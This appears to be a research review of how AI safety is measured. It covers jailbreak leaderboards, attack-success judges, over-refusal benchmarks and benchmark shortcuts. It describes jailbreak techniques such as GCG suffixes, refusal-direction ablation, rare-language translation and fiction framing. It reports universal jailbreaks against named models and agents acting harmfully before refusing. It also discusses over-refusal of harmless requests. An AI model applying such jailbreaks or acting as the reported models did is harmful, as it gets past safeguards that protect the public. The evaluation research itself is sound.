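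The formula overestimates here because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a model always complies with 1.4% of harmful requests and never with the rest. Its average failure rate is 1.4%, but an attacker who repeats one request fifty times still has only a 1.4% chance of success. FAR.AI found that simply repeating a request achieved little. When it submitted all 360 requests ten times each with no jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

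Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan lists 5.7 million messages from 4,508 contestants, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a contestant who sent the average number, more than 1,200, would almost certainly have broken a model. Yet only 1,179 contestants, about a quarter, ever did. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, so lack of skill can't explain the whole difference.

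An attacker who learns from each failure, however, may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the 51% could be too low. It could also be too high, because a developer that notices dozens of suspicious requests may close the account before the attacker makes fifty attempts.

A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts the attacker made, what they cost and whether the attacker could change approach. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, some Chinese open-weight models broke within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. But skilled contestants could usually break those too within about a day. A tester who recorded only whether each model eventually broke would have rated most of them the same.

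Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of effort. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, uses the time his team needs to attack a model, which he calls a "pretty rough metric". That time depends on the team's skill, just as FAR.AI's prices depend on its software. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading individual jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use.

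### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's attacks don't adapt to the model's replies, and even the follow-up messages are scripted. An adaptive attacker drops what fails and builds on what nearly works. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for a later version because running a separate search against each model for every request would cost too much.

A fixed list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is because developers can train the model to refuse those attacks or close variants without fixing the underlying weakness. FAR.AI adapted techniques instead of copying published prompts because it expected developers to have blocked those prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues saw the same problem when they retrained a model on old attacks and a new search still found attacks that worked on it.

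The average result of a fixed test also includes attacks that a competent attacker would abandon. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The expert favoured techniques that had worked in the past and didn't tailor the attacks to any model. Both sets of attacks did best against the same models in the same fields, so they seem to have exploited the same weaknesses.

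Attacks that drew on expertise but not on feedback all failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Their test is therefore least informative about the models that did best.

Other evidence suggests that those models' safeguards can be bypassed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that testers found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the problem and restored access on July 1, about two weeks before FAR.AI ran its test. The episode shows that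 somebody found a way through the earlier safeguards within days of release, though it doesn't show that the repaired ones were weak.

Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the team broke every frontier model it attacked, although some had become much harder to break. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The leaderboard tests models against low-effort attacks that other developers already know how to stop, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a more persistent attacker.

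### Models that refuse too much

The FAR.AI test contains only harmful requests, so a program that refused every message would pass it. A filter that blocked every question about biology, including homework questions, would pass the biology part.

Detecting this requires harmless requests that a model might mistake for harmful ones. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of these, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also has 200 unsafe requests. Testers sort each response into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, and the false refusal rate is the share of safe requests that the model refuses. Testers use the unsafe requests to check whether a model with a low false refusal rate just answers everything.

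XSTest is small because people wrote its prompts. For OR-Bench (2024), Cui and colleagues automated the work by having language models write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Other models then removed any that remained harmful, leaving 80,000 prompts in ten categories. About 1,000 of them form a harder set, chosen because strong models tended to refuse them, and a further 600 prompts are harmful. The harder set is useful for comparing models, but its refusal rates will overstate how often models wrongly refuse ordinary users. If the checking models miss a harmful prompt, a model that correctly refuses it will be marked wrong.

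Artificial Analysis uses a version of OR-Bench as one of the five tests in its Safety Index. Three others are adapted from public tests, and the company built the fifth to see whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. The index score is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Refusals count for more because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response.

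The weights given to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals get two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary average, A scores 85 and B scores 92. If they get nine-tenths, A scores 94 and B about 91. The type of mean also matters. With two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a program that refused everything would score 67 in an ordinary average but zero in a harmonic mean, because a harmonic mean is zero whenever either part is zero.

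False refusals are a particular problem in cybersecurity. Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students and defenders, who need many of the same tools as attackers. Scale's graders therefore give each conversation two scores. They rate how harmful the request is before reading the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

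The two scores together determine a failure's severity. Providing a working vulnerability scanner is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. If the user names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method. Graders also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. To test for this, Scale's testers write four versions of one topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, much as CheckList's users test whether an answer changes in the expected direction.

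Scale's published percentages come from a simpler test, in which it gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse in September 2026. A judge model marked a response as a violation if it was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, 44%. Every frontier model available only through its developer had a rate below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Each prompt was a single message, so these rates don't measure how well the models keep refusing over a long conversation, which is how Oathout and colleagues recommend judging them.

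### Refusals by the model and blocks by filters

When a commercial chatbot doesn't answer a request, either the model has refused or a separate filter has stopped the request. Filters can act before the model writes anything, while it is reasoning or after it has finished. Timm and colleagues recorded how often the developers' systems rejected a request before the model began to write. The table shows the results for their more technical requests, without a jailbreak.

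| Model | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Explosives | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 2.8% | 80.6% | 5.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |

Biology is the only field in which all four systems blocked most requests, and the only one in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any model. This suggests that the filters helped. But FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry and explosives, where its system blocked few requests in advance, so either the model's own refusals or later filters must have been effective too. Claude Fable 5's system stopped every plain request before the model saw it, so these figures don't show whether the model itself would have refused.

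Testing a model with its filters may not show how it behaves for people who can use it without them. AI Safety Newsletter describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave to trusted organisations, as Fable 5 without the safeguards, so a good result for Fable 5 may be little evidence of how Mythos would perform. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any safety filters, since that is how a determined attacker would use each kind. Its scores are realistic in that respect, but a gap between a commercial model and an open-weight one could come from the filters, the training or both.

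Agents can also refuse too late. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, according to 凤凰网, the model eventually refused but had already taken an action. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. FAR.AI scored only the text of replies and did not test the models as agents, so its test could not have detected this kind of failure.

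## Eight ways of deciding whether an attack succeeded

Samvelyan and colleagues found with Rainbow Teaming that two classifiers can give very different counts of successes for the same attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) investigated where researchers' standards of success come from and how much those standards affect results. They reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, then applied eight evaluators from those papers to the same model outputs.

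### Where the standards come from

Of the 76 papers, 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR), but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the evaluating model, and 23 gave none. A few papers combined approaches. The review covers academic conferences up to June 2025 and excludes preprints and company reports, so the proportions may differ in other work.

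Researchers often take their standards of success from the prompt sets they reuse. AdvBench, the set that appeared most often in the review, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). With AdvBench, an attack succeeds if the model makes a "reasonable attempt" to carry out one of its harmful instructions. HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), has 510 harmful behaviours, including 110 that come with an image. Its makers tried to exclude requests that many people might make for innocent reasons.

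Fourteen papers used a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counted any response that contained none of them as a success. Thirty-nine used classifiers, and 35 used a judge prompt, which asks a general-purpose language model whether the attack succeeded. Only 13 used human annotators, often alongside an automated evaluator.

### One set of responses, eight verdicts

Wan and colleagues tested two attacks on two of Meta's older open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using all 520 AdvBench instructions. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request, while refusal-direction ablation alters the model internally to suppress refusals. This produced 2,080 responses, and the first author labelled each of the 1,040 from GCG as a success or failure.

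The table compares the evaluators with those labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the same scale as Fleiss's kappa, with 1 for perfect agreement.

| Evaluator | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 37 refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
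| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |

Accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a program that marked every response as a failure would match the human labels 95% of the time. All eight evaluators rejected 918 responses and accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 labelled successes. So all eight accepted only 10 of the 122 responses that at least one of them accepted. The annotator must have rejected at least one of those 10, because only nine labelled successes lie outside the 112.

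An evaluator can also get the overall success rate right while misclassifying individual responses. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale counted 48 successes, as many as the annotator, but it missed 16 of hers and counted 16 that she had not.

That judge's rate also depends on the cutoff. The researchers counted scores of 3 and above as successes. If they had counted only the maximum score, as some papers do, the ASR would have fallen from 4.6% to 1.3% and kappa from 0.65 to 0.31. The 0–10 judge's ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as the cutoff changed, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

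### Two answers to which model is weaker

Under GCG, six of the eight evaluators gave the two models attack success rates within one percentage point of each other, as the human labels did. But the HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 a higher rate than Llama 3 (4.4% versus 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 3 the higher rate (7.7% versus 3.5%). A paper using the HarmBench classifier and one using OpenAI Moderation could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the same responses.

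Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 34% chance of finding at least one difference when none exists. Wan and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. After the correction, the OpenAI Moderation gap was still significant (corrected p-value 0.03), but the HarmBench gap was not (uncorrected p-value 0.03).

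Yet the remaining gap came mostly from errors. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had marked as failures, and 32 of these contained a refusal phrase. OpenAI Moderation reads the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The statistical test could rule out chance, but it couldn't show that the evaluator was reacting to the way Llama 3 worded its refusals. The HarmBench classifier made the opposite error, missing 16 of the 26 labelled successes for Llama 3. Of those 16, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews.

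The human labels don't prove that the models are equally vulnerable, either. With 520 prompts per model, the 0.8-point difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 points. Kaur calculates that a set of this size would detect a halving of a 1% harm rate only about 23% of the time, and that detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 3,700 prompts per model.

Because one person made all the labels, the study can't show how often another careful reader would have disagreed. The annotator wrote her criterion after a pilot, fixed it before labelling, and labelled without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. This guards against some bias, but a kappa of 0.81 still measures agreement with one person's standard. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

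### Doing what was asked and causing harm

Suppose someone asks a model for fake news, and it writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. A check for refusal phrases would count this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse. A human reader might count it as a failure because nobody would be fooled. Wan and colleagues use this example to distinguish instruction compliance (whether the model did what it was asked) from harmful consequence (whether the output could cause harm).

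Their annotation rule set a different standard for success depending on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the model agreed and gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the output had to be plausibly capable of causing harm. Applying the rule still required knowledge that an annotator might lack. A programmer can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

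HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly attempts the harmful task, even if the code it writes is faulty. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities. Otherwise, a model could look safe because it was incompetent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to measure how much a response would help an attacker. Their evaluator, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero. It rates other responses from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing they are, then converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5.

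The distinction matters because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers. Counting compliance therefore overstates how much usable help an attacker gets. But it is still useful to a developer, because a more capable model with the same weakness might produce a working version of the faulty code.

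### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. The second is that the measurements are valid estimates of those quantities. A medical trial would lack conceptual coherence if it compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

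They found a similar mismatch in a 2023 paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The paper's own attack generated 392 responses to each request and chose the most promising, while GCG generated only one. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses increased, and got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model and requests, although with a different judge.

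Even when the rates estimate comparable things, the evaluator can distort them. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected ASR for single responses is

*ASR = (share of successes detected × α) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − α))*

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one system, the judge detects 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the measured ASR is 60%. On the other, it detects 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured ASR is 46%. OpenAI Moderation's error rate also differed between systems in Wan and colleagues' data, where it wrongly flagged about 2% of the failed attacks on Llama 2 but 7% of those on Llama 3.

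The comparison between attacks was much more robust. Refusal-direction ablation scored far above GCG on both models under every evaluator, and all the differences remained significant after Holm's correction. Ablation scored between 66% and 97%, while GCG never exceeded 8%. The gap varied from 58 to 91 points, which is too large for any plausible pattern of errors to reverse the ranking. A flawed evaluator can therefore still support a ranking if its errors are small compared with the difference between the attacks.

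However, the ranking applies only to the attacks as Wan and colleagues ran them. They gave GCG 100 search steps, while the original paper used 500 and reported an 84% ASR on Llama 2 7B for requests that the search had not used. Mazeika and colleagues reported 32% for GCG on the same model. The three studies differ in their prompts, search effort and evaluators, so we can't tell from their figures (84%, 32% and 4%) whether GCG is a strong attack. Ablation also requires altering the model, which an attacker can't do to a commercial chatbot.

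Rankings are less stable when more attacks are compared. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 AdvBench requests. Translating requests into languages that are rare in training data ranked first, with an ASR of 96.0%, when responses were checked against a list of refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when another language model judged them by StrongREJECT's criteria. One reason was that the models often translated the request back into English instead of answering it, as they did in 31 of 50 responses chosen for inspection.

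Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking without changing the evaluator. On one model, repeatedly rewording a request beat wrapping it in science fiction by 64% to 32%, but the rewording attack had 25 responses and the fiction attack had one. When they gave each attack five responses, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. They didn't test these differences for significance, and the evaluators in the main comparison didn't always score the same response from each batch. But a swing from first place to last is hard to attribute to those limitations alone, especially since the translated requests so often drew no answer.

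### One standard evaluator and its cost

Mazeika and colleagues wanted everyone to use the same evaluator. They found at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and showed that changing the length of the responses could alter the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. Their benchmark, HarmBench, therefore fixes the response length and supplies a standard classifier. This let them compare 18 attacks on 33 models, which they could not have done with the published figures. They found no attack that worked on every model and no model that resisted every attack. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had found that larger RLHF models were harder to attack.

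The standard evaluators also agree well with human labels. Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, a list of refusal phrases overestimated success by 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.01 for both HarmBench and the main version of StrongREJECT. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on the same 400 labelled responses. StrongREJECT matched the labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, did best at 92.3%. Its developers had created that dataset, but JADES also came first on a second one.

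*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, did little better than chance. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Using the same classifier for both models would not cancel out errors that differ between them.

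Much of the contrast with Mu's results probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. The choice of responses also mattered in Wan and colleagues' data, where the HarmBench classifier matched the human label on 97% of all 1,040 responses but on only about four-fifths of the 112 on which the evaluators disagreed. The near-chance figures are therefore a serious reason to distrust judges on the doubtful responses that determine an ASR, but they don't describe how judges perform on all responses.

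Standardising on one evaluator also gives attackers a fixed target. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand, an attack that generates 1,000 independent responses to a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* generated up to 10,000 responses per request. It had the highest ASR in one comparison, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Adding judges may not solve this, because the judges sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict, and judges can also respond to features unrelated to harm.

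A common evaluator is still useful if researchers check its errors on each model and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. They can label a sample of responses by hand, estimate how often the evaluator misses successes and raises false alarms, and rearrange the earlier formula:

*α = (ASR − share of failures wrongly flagged) / (share of successes detected − share of failures wrongly flagged)*

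For the two systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) and (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), both of which equal 0.5. The correction works less well when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 5%, a two-point error in the estimated false-alarm rate can shift the result by almost half its value. Annotators must also follow a stated rule about compliance and consequence when labeling, because the correction can only bring the evaluator closer to the standard they applied.

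## Benchmarks that can be answered without the question

Multiple-choice tests avoid disputes over judges, because a program can mark them by comparing letters. But a correct letter doesn't show how the model chose it, and a bias in the dataset may have revealed the answer. Researchers look for such a bias with a partial-input test, in which they hide something the model should need, such as the question, and check whether it can still find the answer. To interpret the result, they need only an answer key and the score expected from guessing.

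### Labels that one sentence gives away

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right 67% of the time on the dataset SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%. A parallel study, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), tested models that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and they clearly beat always giving the most common label on six.

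The clues came from habits that made the crowdworkers' job quicker. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral, they often added a purpose or a cause. For contradiction, they used words like "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats often appeared in contradictions, probably because many of the original photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

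Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. Still, 72.7% is far above chance on questions where the classifier's clues fail, so that model must have learned more than those clues.

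### Do models follow the shortcut?

A partial-input test shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model uses it when given the whole input. To test that, researchers build a challenge set of examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned to treat a premise as entailing any sentence made from its own words. This rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The training data did little to discourage the rule, with 2,158 examples supporting it and 261 contradicting it. Hiding the premise would not reveal this shortcut, because a model needs both sentences to use it.

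"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested whether models assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. Its challenge set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. In half of them, this rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. Four models, including BERT, were nearly always right when the rules worked but usually scored below 10% when they failed, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had changed places. Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%).

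Adding 30,000 similar examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, largely fixed the problem on HANS. But when McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT got every example of one omitted type wrong. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a premise in the passive voice never entails anything. As with the chatbot that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained, testing only the cases covered by the extra training would have missed the remaining weakness.

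Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They chose 600 examples that a simple classifier or a partial-input model had labelled correctly. They kept the sentence containing the clue and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. A model that used only the clue would keep giving the old label and score zero. RoBERTa, trained on the biased data, averaged about 73% on the edited SNLI examples, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. It did worst, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment.

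RoBERTa therefore used the context most of the time, though the clue may have misled it in some cases. This doesn't contradict the HANS results, which concern a different shortcut and mostly older models. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on partial input, depending on the task and dataset.

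### Choosing an answer from the options alone

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a similar test, in which the tester shows a model the options and hides the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), language models prompted this way beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues went further and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to pick the correct option without the question. If a benchmark came with training questions, they trained on those. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test questions and measured accuracy on the other half.

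| Benchmark | Subject | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in a scene | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | Corrected subset of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

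Making a test harder did not necessarily remove the clues. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number per question from four to ten. The score expected from random guessing fell from 25% to 10%, but the classifier's score rose slightly. TruthfulQA cut its options to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well, and the classifier still scored 83%.

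These scores measure how well a program can tell right options from wrong ones after training on the answers to half the test. A model taking the test normally hasn't had that training. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so the 41% does not mean that 41 points of another model's score come from shortcuts.

The 51% on MMMU-Pro is the most surprising result, because the classifier received neither the question nor the image. The benchmark's makers had also started by removing questions that text-only models could answer. But Chandak and colleagues combined two versions of MMMU-Pro that present the same questions in different formats. If copies of a question landed in both the training and test halves, the classifier could have recognised some options, which would inflate the score.

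Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a model on the text of the original MMMU and tested it on held-out questions. The training raised its score by about five points at most. It helped much more on two visual benchmarks that build questions from templates, adding 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video. Over half the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". Without any such training, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to its existing knowledge.

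Newer models also score well with parts of a test missing. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 96.3% on a set of reading-comprehension questions and 67.4% after the researchers removed the passages. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that four frontier models kept an average of 70–80% of their scores on six visual benchmarks without seeing the images or videos. It also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so a tester who gives that instruction may underestimate how well a model can do without the image.

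Designers can make benchmarks that are hard to pass without the full question. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) introduces 522 visual tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% with the images or videos and 6.6% without them. The model passed only four tasks on all three blind attempts, which suggests that most of its blind successes were lucky guesses.

### Marking written answers instead

Chandak and colleagues propose hiding the options rather than the question. Their method, answer matching, has three steps:

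1. The model reads the question without the options and writes an answer.
2. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, this answer and the correct option from the original test.
3. The matcher decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Matching an answer to a known correct one is easier than judging it without one. The researchers compared the two tasks on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement using Scott's pi, which has the same scale as kappa. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times larger, scored 0.98 as a matcher but 0.72 as a judge without the correct answer.

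Marks from a multiple-choice version of the same problems scored only 0.26, mainly because the model often picked the right option for problems it could not solve without the options. Dataset bias may not explain all of that gap, since someone who can't solve an equation can still try each option in it.

For questions with answers in words, the researchers graded 800 responses by hand on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only responses to questions that both graders thought made sense without options and had a single answer. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. But the human graders, like the matchers, compared each response with the official answer, so both would accept the same mistakes in the answer key.

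Changing the format lowered scores on the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions by more than 20% and moved several models up or down the rankings. Many questions make no sense without their options, and removing those questions cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a vague answer or several answers given at once.

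### When success without the question is legitimate

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model won't necessarily use a shortcut when it is given the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested this with groups of questions that share the same options but have different answers, so a model can't get every answer right from the options alone. No model fell far in the rankings, so shortcuts can't be the only reason those models ranked highly, although they could still have raised every model's scores.

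A model may also find the answer by legitimate reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote for 180 ARC questions. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered wrongly.

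Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions before. But the difference between 83% and 9% makes it doubtful that shallow clues explain most of the correct answers.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in a tool for auditing benchmarks. Three models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the missing question. The tool reports a shortcut only if their answer is right and their guess at the question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but the tool classed only 6% of the questions as having shortcuts. Across 12 benchmarks, removing badly written questions changed the ranking of ten models, but removing questions with shortcuts did not.

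The 6% is probably too low. The same tool found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online with their answers. A model that had memorized one of these could name the missing question, and the tool would then classify its success as harmless. There is also error in the judge that compares the guessed and real questions, which agrees with human labels only at a kappa of 0.61.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A model needs some knowledge of biology to rule out a false statement about spiders, so a biology test still measures something relevant when the model answers that way. But if a model can infer the answer to a reading test question without the passage, its score doesn't show that it can read the passage.

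### Filtering out the questions that leak

One fix is adversarial filtering, in which designers remove or rewrite questions that a model can answer by a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that this can create new clues. If designers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two categories and become a clue to those instead. HellaSwag's designers had replaced wrong endings that a classifier could easily reject, yet Chandak and colleagues' classifier still scored 87%.

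*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested whether a filter built with one model works against others. Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's official exam for appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options eight times, in random orders and without the question. Ovcharov removed the questions that the model answered correctly at least five times, which left 8,128.

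| Model | Score on the remaining questions, options only |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for filtering) | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% |

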